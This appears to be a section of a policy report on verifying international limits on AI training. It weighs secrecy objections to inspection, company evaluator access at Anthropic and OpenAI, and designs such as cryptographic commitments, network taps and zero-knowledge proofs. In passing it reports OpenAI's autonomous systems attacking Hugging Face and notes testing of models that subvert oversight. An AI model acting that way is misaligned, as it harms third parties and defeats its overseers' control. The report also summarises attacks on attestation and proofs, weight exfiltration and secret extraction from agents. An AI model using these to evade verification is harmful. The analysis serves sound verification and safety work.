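Some proposals would restrict capabilities research rather than the models it produces. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary of such research is fuzzy, since work on safety or products can also make models more capable. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than misclassify capabilities research as harmless. They also point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research is a simple definition and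 hard to game. Broad bans are generally easier to check than narrow ones for this reason, but they also stop more useful work.

Violations of bans on particular uses are the hardest to detect. A forbidden request to a model can look much like a permitted one, and answering it takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training. Military secrecy makes weapons uses harder still to check. Within a known data center, inspectors could read the records, though Dean and Larsen's scheme leaves out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them. Outside known data centers, inspectors may have no records to read. Scher and Thiergart think that policing use requires knowing about every running copy of a model, which means the weights must never have escaped. A government that kept one copy on a few undeclared servers could break the rule for years while using less electricity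 than a supermarket.

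## The claim that inspection would expose too much

Inspectors with unlimited access could probably catch a large forbidden training run at any data center they knew about. But the most reliable checks require the host to reveal the most. To re-run a sample of declared jobs, for example, inspectors need the code, the data and often the model. Some critics accept that such checks would work but expect states and companies to refuse them, because inspectors would learn far more than whether the host had complied.

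Baker and colleagues define confidentiality in AI verification as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. States also worry about what inspectors would learn about their armed forces and intelligence agencies. These secrets have different owners, and exposure would harm each in a different way.

### Model weights

The company that trained a model holds its weights, which its government may also regard as a national asset. Several checks could give inspectors access to the weights or to data about them. A thorough test for dangerous abilities may involve training the model a little further, which requires the weights. Re-running part of a training job requires loading the weights saved partway through. Devices that tap the connections between chips during training would pick up the updates to the weights.

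Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Someone who steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto a few servers. The loss is also permanent because a company cannot recall a stolen file, whereas an army can move a launcher after inspectors learn its position.

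Such a leak would also defeat the purpose of the running rule, which is to keep states from obtaining certain models. The thief could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Letting inspectors send questions to a model without giving them its weights is much safer for the owner, although a rival can use a large collection of answers to train an imitation. It is also a weaker test, because inspectors don't give the model extra training.

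Governments have sometimes tried to keep model weights from rivals. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

### Trade secrets

AI companies keep their algorithms and training recipes secret. A recipe includes which data to use, in what proportions, and how long to spend on each stage of training. Inspectors who read the code would learn the recipe, and detailed job logs would reveal much of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

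Chip companies also have secrets at stake. A verifier who relies on features built into a chip needs to know that the chip contains no hidden way around them. Baker and colleagues list scanning a chip's physical layout and checking it against the design files as a research task. The chip's designer, which may be a company that never makes AI models, would have to supply those files.

Ideas are harder to contain than model weights. Guards can stop an inspector from carrying out a drive, but not from remembering that a certain change to the training process worked, which may take only a sentence to describe. Such leaks would also make the treaty harder to verify. If an inspector brought home an algorithm three times as efficient, their own state could train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, and the smaller run would be easier to hide.

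Still, the damage would be limited. Researchers already move between American AI companies and take what they know with them, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Training recipes also go out of date as methods improve. A company would lose something to a foreign inspector, but much of what it lost would be a lead that was already shrinking. Its government has more to fear if the inspector's country is well behind in AI and has few other ways to learn.

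### Training data

Companies hold training data that other people have claims on. Inspectors would see this data if they re-ran training jobs or searched it for forbidden material. To enforce a ban on particular uses, they would also have to look at records of what customers asked the model to do.

Some of this information is personal. European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose protections the EU does not consider adequate, and customers may have told a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Copyright also gives companies their own reason for secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. A company with similar material on its servers could want to keep inspectors away from its data even if it had never attempted a forbidden training run.

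State-secrets law could block inspectors altogether. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty inspector is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a company manager might still refuse to open a file for fear of breaking the law.

These obstacles are mostly legal, and the states negotiating a treaty could change the law to authorise transfers for inspection and bar inspectors from passing evidence to private litigants. Concerns about training data alone therefore seem unlikely to stop a treaty that governments want. The exception is data that an intelligence agency collected, which raises the same concerns as the state's other security secrets.

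### National-security programs

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that serve them hold the remaining secrets. A register of chips would show where their machines are, power meters would show how heavily they are used, and job logs would show what they are running. Interviews would identify the people who operate them.

Harack and colleagues explain that if a military regards its chips as a crucial part of its power, it will not want an adversary to know where all of them are. Even in peacetime, a list of locations would help someone plan a cyberattack. An inspection visit would also reveal the routes of the power lines, the cooling equipment and the security arrangements, which would help an attacker disable the site. Harack and colleagues also mention the risk that inspections could show a state to be weaker than it pretends, which would give a government that had exaggerated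 its AI program a reason to refuse them.

Much of this matters less for ordinary commercial sites. Harack and colleagues expect businesses to tolerate disclosing locations more readily than militaries would. They also point out that a check does not harm security if the other side's spies already know everything it would reveal. A large commercial data center is visible from space, so listing it reveals little, though which of its halls do government work is more likely to be secret.

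Commercial and military computing overlap. In 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, for work at every level of classification. Cloud companies keep classified systems separate from their other systems, so inspectors could visit most commercial data halls without coming near the classified systems.

A treaty could not exempt classified systems. A missile treaty can ignore an army's office computers, but the running rule has to account for nearly every advanced chip, whoever owns it. In a country with a million newer chips, exempting even 1% would leave enough to finish a forbidden run in about four months. This is the strongest argument for political infeasibility, because the rule requires information about the places states most want to hide, even if inspectors are careful and honest.

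### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" as part of their theory of why some technologies are so hard to limit. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so that alone explains little about why some are harder to limit than others. They ask two more specific questions.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military version is developed separately, how states deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. When the uses look alike, an observer can watch a state cheat without realizing it, so the verifier needs closer inspections.

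The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely a state uses it, the more an inspector learns about things the treaty does not cover. A visit to a drone factory to check a limit on armed drones could expose the power systems in commercial drones, or show how many military drones the country could build in wartime.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
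|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few information problems, and several treaties | Warships and aircraft: limits that states check from outside or through restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections, which reveal little about other forces | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies in this way. Five fell into the last group, the dead zone. Only one of those five produced a treaty, the ban on biological weapons, and it has no formal verification system. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and telling them apart would require access to a system's inner workings. Because so many other products and weapons will depend on AI, states would fear what that access would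 reveal.

AI data centers fit the description fairly well. The buildings are easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell what work is done inside them. An operator can switch from planning deliveries to designing weapons by changing the software. One site may serve banks, hospitals and government offices.

However, the prediction about AI is an extrapolation from 24 technologies, all of them weapons or the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, partly because states gain little from limiting them. If that also holds for AI, the lack of agreements would be due more to states' weak interest in limits than to what inspections would expose.

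The theory is also mainly about distinguishing military from civilian use, which the running rule does not require. The rule applies to any training run above the threshold, so inspectors need to determine a run's size, which is still hard, but not its purpose.

Integration also depends on the threshold. AI as a whole is used almost everywhere, but only some clusters can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a reasonable time. A state could put those clusters on separate sites, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible. Inspectors there would learn little about hospitals or submarines. Verifying a rule on very large runs would then be more like nuclear inspection than like verifying a ban on drones. At 10²⁵ operations the advantage shrinks, because many more organisations have enough chips for a run of that size. Better algorithms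 force the threshold down, so they make inspection more intrusive as well as less reliable.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour in such cases, by watching for harmful acts instead of limiting who may possess the technology. They acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done, so this is a poor substitute for a ban meant to stop a dangerous model from being built.

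### Who objects, and to what

"They would never let inspectors in" combines the objections of companies, governments and armed forces, which would not accept the same remedies.

A company mainly fears that inspection will expose its secrets to competitors. It wants some control over who the inspectors are, a period when they may not work for a rival, and time to remove confidential details before they publish anything. It might even welcome foreign inspectors if its competitors abroad had to admit them too.

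A government that fears theft by the inspectors' own government would gain little from such terms, because a promise not to work for another company does not bind an intelligence service. It would want the weights to stay on machines that the inspectors cannot copy from. Securing the weights would not reassure a military that fears attack, because an enemy could use the building's address even if every file inside were safe. Delaying disclosure by a year may protect a training recipe, which could lose most of its value in that time, but it would do less to protect a data center's location, which will probably not have changed.

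Harack and colleagues suggest that methods good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies would probably also protect companies and individuals. That seems right for a method that reveals only whether the state complied. A cheaper remedy that works for one of these groups won't necessarily work for the others, so a treaty may need several remedies, or may have to leave out the areas where none works.

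The objectors also differ in power. A government that wants a treaty can compensate a company or compel it to cooperate, although a large company can lobby the government not to seek one. The armed forces are part of the state that has to consent, and ministers will find it harder to overrule a warning that inspection would help an enemy choose targets than to overrule a company. Secrecy objections are therefore most likely to block a treaty that covers military computing.

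### What companies now allow

The claim about companies can be tested, because two leading developers gave outsiders access in late 2026. The arrangements followed an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

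*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, summarises the terms with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

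These terms were a clear improvement on the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier METR engagement in which the reviewers worked only from an internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but did neither.

The first results under deeper access came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Its right to redact covered any non-public information, a wider scope than the categories announced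 three weeks earlier.

Even so, METR was able to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. What they may see depends on the assessment and can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Two of the assessors published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

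| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
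| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any additional access. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

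Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

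The limits matter because useful checks may need more access than these terms allow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and others depend on how well the company monitors it. Outside evaluators can judge these risks only from inside the company. If that is correct, a treaty on how safely states develop AI would need more access than OpenAI was willing to give assessors it had chosen.

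Together, the agreements weaken the claim that companies will not show their secrets to anyone. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two direct competitors have trusted the same outsider with confidential information. Their fear of each other is evidently manageable, at least when they can redact material and vet the staff involved.

### Why a foreign inspector is different

Consent to inspection by METR does not imply consent to an inspector from a rival state. When Anthropic removes evidence from a report, the public can decide whether to take METR's word for the conclusion. The most important difference under a treaty is that inspectors have to convince the other government, which is also the party the host most wants to keep the evidence from. If the evidence were removed, that government would have to trust the inspectors, and if they were its own nationals, the secrets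 would already have reached it.

Companies also keep control over voluntary evaluators. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. These are serious weaknesses in a check, but they also help explain why a company would agree to it. A treaty inspector would be a stranger, and the host could not send the inspector away without being accused of a violation.

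Companies also have more legal protection against domestic evaluators than against treaty inspectors. An American company can sue an American researcher who leaks its secrets, but treaty inspectors usually have immunity and can return to their own countries. Even a company willing to admit Chinese inspectors might need a government licence, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

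OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary work with both American and British government bodies, so an agency's being foreign is not enough to prevent cooperation. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and its government has no obvious wish to overtake OpenAI. The objection would be much stronger if the agency were Chinese.

Even an honest inspector can leak secrets, because holding them makes it a target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. An international inspectorate with files on every major AI program would attract far more capable attackers.

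### Few refusals on the record

Governments and companies have rarely cited confidentiality in public as a reason to refuse foreign inspection of AI, although they might be expected to if secrecy were already blocking agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI cite confidentiality when they limit what evaluators may publish, but that is different from refusing inspection. The clearest official statement about the danger of disclosure came in 1984, when the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could reveal information at an unacceptable risk.

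The silence is weak evidence in either direction. A government need not refuse an inspection that nobody has formally proposed, and officials may not want to reveal which secrets worry them. But for now, the claim that secrecy prevents an AI ban rests on theory, the history of other technologies and what companies remove from reports. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the same difficulties. They think workable compromises between transparency and security are likely for most of the agreements they studied, with weapons the main exception. If a government named the check it would refuse and the secret it wanted to protect, engineers would have a specific problem to solve.

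## The claim that inspection can be designed to protect secrets

Many engineers who work on verification dispute the secrecy objection's assumption that an inspector has to see a secret to check a claim about it. They propose that machines examine the secret material and report only whether the state followed the rule, so the amount an inspection reveals depends on its design. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such tools would raise the chance of detecting a violation while adding little to what the verifier could use against the prover.

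### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Harack and colleagues describe how this could work for computation in data centers. Suppose a state declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 Blackwell chips, which takes about 116 days. Before the run starts, inspectors examine all the hardware and set up continuous monitoring of it, because a host that could swap machines later could defeat every other check.

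During the run, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that bind the prover to a piece of data without revealing it. These are usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A rival who guessed the contents of a file could confirm the guess by hashing it, so the prover mixes a secret random number into the file before hashing it.

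The prover sends the verifier commitments to its code, its training data and the copies of the weights it saves during training, and keeps the originals. If the weights take up one terabyte and the prover saves a copy every hour, it has to store about 2.8 petabytes by the end of training. The verifier's hashes of those copies take up less than 100 kilobytes.

Later, the verifier asks to check part of the run. The prover sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data center that the two states build, maintain and guard together, and where neither can read the data. Computers there hash the originals again. If the results match the commitments, the prover has handed over the data it used, not a version it altered afterwards. The computers then test the data against the rule. For instance, they could re-run the hour between two saved copies, confirm that the declared code and data turn the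 first copy into the second, and count the operations. Repeating that hour of work by 10,000 chips would take 500 chips about 20 hours.

Only the result of the check leaves the building, so the verifier learns whether the part it picked was as declared without seeing any of the code, data or weights.

The same arrangement could check rules about content. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that limits coding text to 5% of a model's training data. A human inspector would have to look through the data to check this, but a program in the neutral data center could measure the share of coding text and report only whether it was within the limit.

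Sometimes the verifier has secrets too. If a rule requires a model to pass a safety test, a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them. Harack and colleagues therefore let the verifier submit secret tests, but then the prover has to worry that a "test" is really a program that copies the model's weights. They suggest that researchers work on "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a hidden test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

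The neutral data center is also an obvious target, since it would sometimes hold weights from the best models of both countries. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for building one among the research still needed.

### Whose hardware makes the commitments

A chip that hashed one file while training on another would defeat the scheme, so someone must verify that the commitments match the files used in training. Harack and colleagues propose two versions of the scheme, which differ in the hardware that makes the commitments.

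The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some processors that keeps data hidden from everyone outside the chip, including the owner of the machine. The chip can also sign a statement of which code it ran, called an attestation, with a private key the manufacturer built into it. Nvidia's H100 chips have this feature, and Nvidia has advertised that on Blackwell chips it works across large clusters at nearly normal speed. A treaty could therefore start with hardware that already exists. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the technology as suited to limited tasks on a single chip, and not yet to attesting a full frontier training run.

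Confidential computing was designed to protect cloud customers from hackers and curious employees, and Nvidia did not intend the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's protections. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected area. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. This is acceptable to cloud customers because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers, but a state that wants to cheat on a treaty owns the building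 and has a strong motive. Cameras and inspectors would make such an attack much harder, which is one reason Harack and colleagues also want continuous monitoring.

Even good guarding does not help if the chip itself is compromised. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not left the American government a secret way to forge attestations, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei and China. Neither could check by examining a finished chip, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping them destroy it. Taking apart a few dozen chips would not show that the rest were safe, since no known test proves that two chips are identical. Watching the chips being designed and made might work, but it would expose some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets.

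The second version avoids the problem by not trusting the AI chips at all. Devices on the network links commit to all the traffic, since a rival's chip has to receive data and send out results over some link, whatever it contains. These devices don't need the performance of an AI chip, so older factories could make them from simpler parts that both sides can examine, or the two states could manufacture them together. The verifier then has to be sure that no signals can leave the building another way. Harack and colleagues say this is getting harder as transmitters shrink, but inspectors can at least search a building without destroying it.

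The two versions could run side by side, so a cheater would have to defeat both. Network equipment and commitments are mature, though the cost of installing the devices at scale is unknown. On-chip mechanisms that do not exist yet would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

### Cankaya's design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya that MIRI published in June 2026, develops the network approach in more detail. It assumes the worst case, in which both governments have the best hackers in the world and all of each country's companies work with their government. The design has no neutral data center, because confidential data never leaves the prover's site, even in encrypted form.

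One design starts with network taps on the links that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap copies the traffic with an optical splitter. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so either side can check it under a microscope. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends out only the hashes. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap is not leaking other information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind, which double-checks the hashes using processors that the two sides do not both have to trust.

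At any later time, the verifier can pick some hashes at random. The prover must then bring the traffic those hashes were made from into a sealed auditing room on its own site, which might hold only three racks of computers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply one set of computers. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the declared work and decides whether it was allowed. Each state has to trust only its own computers, because a result leaves the room only if all three sets produce the same output. The verifier's computers therefore cannot add a stolen secret to the result, and the prover's computers cannot approve a false record on their own.

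If the machines disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a protocol for a similar situation, in which two servers give different answers and at least one is honest. The protocol finds the honest server in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so doubling the size adds only a few steps.

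Results can also differ when nobody is cheating, because AI chips round numbers as they add them and the result depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, for inference, software can reproduce the rounding exactly, even on different hardware, if the prover records a few details, such as how many requests a chip processed together. The prover does not have to slow down its own machines. The demonstration covered several kinds of Nvidia chip, but the working paper describes the software as an unoptimised proof of concept for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger.

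A verifier can limit its work by checking a small random sample. If a share p of the recorded work is false and the verifier checks n random pieces, the chance of catching at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 0.32% of the operations a million Blackwell chips can perform in a year. The table gives the number of random checks that would all have to come back clean for the verifier to be 95% confident that no such run took place on those chips.

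| Size of the forbidden run | Share of the year's computing | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 0.32% | About 950 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.032% | About 9,500 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.0032% | About 95,000 |

These figures assume that every false record fails its check and that the verifier samples in proportion to computing time, and they cover only the chips behind the taps. Still, they suggest that at known sites, a falling threshold would be more an expense than a fundamental obstacle.

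Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. These are design requirements, not cost estimates. *If you can't trust, then verify* proposes a related early-stage system called the "Glass Perimeter". According to the paper, most of the remaining work is combining existing technologies cheaply.

Training is harder to monitor with taps than inference. A model answering questions can run on a self-contained group of a few hundred chips, which sends little data through the taps. The chips in a big training run exchange so much data that either the monitored group must contain the whole training cluster or the taps must handle the cluster's internal links, probably by randomly sampling the light in the fibres. Whether that works at an affordable price is an open question, and it matters for the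 running rule because that rule is about training.

The sealed room is the most delicate part, because computers chosen by a rival handle the prover's weights there. The rival could program a computer to give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would leak one bit to the rival. Ten unexplained faults a year would leak far too little to steal a one-terabyte model, which is eight trillion bits. But a single fault could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the prover uses a particular algorithm. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a budget for faults and investigate if either side exceeds it.

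### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier's computers would not need access to the prover's secrets, so Cankaya keeps these proofs as a backup in case they become practical.

The prover convinces the verifier that it knows some secret w for which a public calculation C(x, w) gives a stated result y. For a language model, C is the structure of the model, x is the question, y is the answer, and w is the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a trained model's weights and proves that the model reaches a certain score on a public set of texts. The auditor learns that the score is correct and nothing more about the weights. A treaty that limited perplexity, the measure that OpenAI suggested for limits on AI development, could use a proof like this. But a score does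 not show how many operations the training took, so the running rule would need a proof of something else.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove whether a given text was probably in a model's training data while revealing only yes or no. For short texts, the proof takes about 25 seconds, nearly all of it fixed overhead.

The main drawback is that proving a model answered correctly is still thousands of times slower than running it. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) by a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that sampling makes up for much of this. A company that uses 200,000 chips to answer questions could set aside 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If none failed, an inspector could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's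 requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing with model size as zkLLM's did.

*Towards Verifiable AI* reports proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes, but their security depends partly on a statistical argument that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ internally. *NanoZK* (2026) hides both the weights and the user's question from the auditor, but its measured proofs so far cover only components smaller than those of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

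Some limits would remain even if proofs were faster. Most systems require the model's structure to be public, and an AI company may consider that structure a trade secret. Cankaya mentions work that hides the structure too, but for networks that process images. A proof also shows only that some hidden weights give the stated answer, and *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that those weights may be trivial ones that take almost no work to run. A state might then claim that its chips had been busy answering questions when they had been free for something else. The verifier would need separate evidence that the weights belong to a real model.

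### What has worked in practice

The closest thing to a working neutral data center is a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August. In the pilot, the independent AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini model inside a protected part of Google's cloud. AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see AVERI's questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

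The pilot shows that two parties can keep secrets from each other during a real test of a leading model. It does less to solve the trust problem between rival states, because Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, and MINT Research notes that AVERI still had to trust Google. Unlike AVERI, a Chinese inspectorate probably could not accept that, which is why Harack and colleagues want a site under joint control.

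Other projects put an AI system in the inspector's place. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads a developer's private files inside a protected processor and answers the verifier's questions. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the verifier can ask only a limited number of questions. The paper's bound on leakage is about 80 bits per session, which corresponds to about 40 replies at a maximum of two bits each. *Auditor in a box* proposes a similar arrangement for repeated checks of AI companies, on the view that the same problems arise whether METR audits a friendly company or two distrustful states audit each other.

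Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaks in six bounded verification tasks and demonstrated a way to reduce the leakage. This is direct evidence that engineers can measure and reduce intrusiveness, but Daley cautions that success on six tasks does not establish that they could do so for a whole treaty regime facing a hostile state. Under a treaty, the verifier would ask questions for years and could combine every answer with what its spies and satellites had found.

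### Daley's feedback loop

This caveat is part of a larger objection Daley made in August 2026, that compliance reports which look harmless individually can together reveal a secret. A series of attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of which chips were unavailable may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power data, satellite images, job advertisements and publications, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model is due. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them again with better AI.

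A state that fears inspection will expose its secrets restricts the data it provides. The other side then has less evidence of compliance and more reason for doubt. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and revives the original fear. Better AI speeds up this cycle because the software that finds violations also extracts secrets. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

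Several experiments suggest that the measurements used for verification can also expose secrets. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used routine readings from AI chips to tell training from other work. Its data covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. This method could help a verifier, but it also shows how much a few simple readings reveal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies a current sensor on a chip's power supply and notes that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A sensor installed to count operations might therefore leak the model.

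AI auditors have a related weakness. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its ordinary answers carry information about it. An attacker trained to exploit this extracted complete Social Security numbers from AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a good reason to limit an auditor to a few fixed replies.

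Daley's remedy is filterability, which means that the parties should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would specify what each instrument can reveal beyond the compliance claim, then test how much information leaks when a verifier makes repeated queries and combines the answers with other data. It would limit how long anyone may keep the data and give the inspected state records it can audit. Daley also wants expert panels to test claims about evasion under threat models agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot revive the same claims whenever a deal is close. Daley thinks these measures could slow the loop but not end it.

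Parts of filterability already exist. One example is the splitter that shows the prover everything a tap sends out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes another, a system called CORDE that lets a protected AI service disclose a user's information only if it also creates a record the user can inspect. CORDE was built for users of AI services, but an inspected state would want the same guarantee.

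### Whether the loop follows

The loop depends on the verifier having to learn more about the prover to become more certain. This is clearly true of some instruments. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could escape a verifier who reads the power meter and checks the number format that the prover declared. The upper limit is 1.16 in the paper's units, and it falls to 0.34 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work on its own hardware. The lower figure assumes a value for how much the two sides' hardware differs. The meter therefore becomes useful only after the prover discloses much more.

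If that work were re-run in the verifier's own laboratory, the prover would have to reveal its code and data to provide the extra certainty. In a neutral data center or a sealed room, the verifier receives only a pass or a fail, so it could go from 950 checks to 9,500, enough to rule out a run a tenth of the size, without learning any more about the prover's work. With this kind of check, demands for more assurance mostly cost money, which removes the main link in the loop.

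Hashes are also safer to store than power readings, since an analyst in 2035 may be able to learn something from 2027 readings that nobody could see at the time. If the data is mixed with a secret random number before hashing, the analyst will learn nothing from the hash unless someone breaks the hash function. The number and timing of the hashes could still show how busy a site was. To hide this, Cankaya would have the prover's own equipment pass them on in batches or at random times, and a site could go further by sending hashes at a constant rate whether or not its machines were working.

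Some checks even protect the state under inspection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, 2025) showed that checking a model's answers can help detect someone smuggling out its weights hidden in them, with minimal overhead. A state worried about theft would have its own reasons to want that check.

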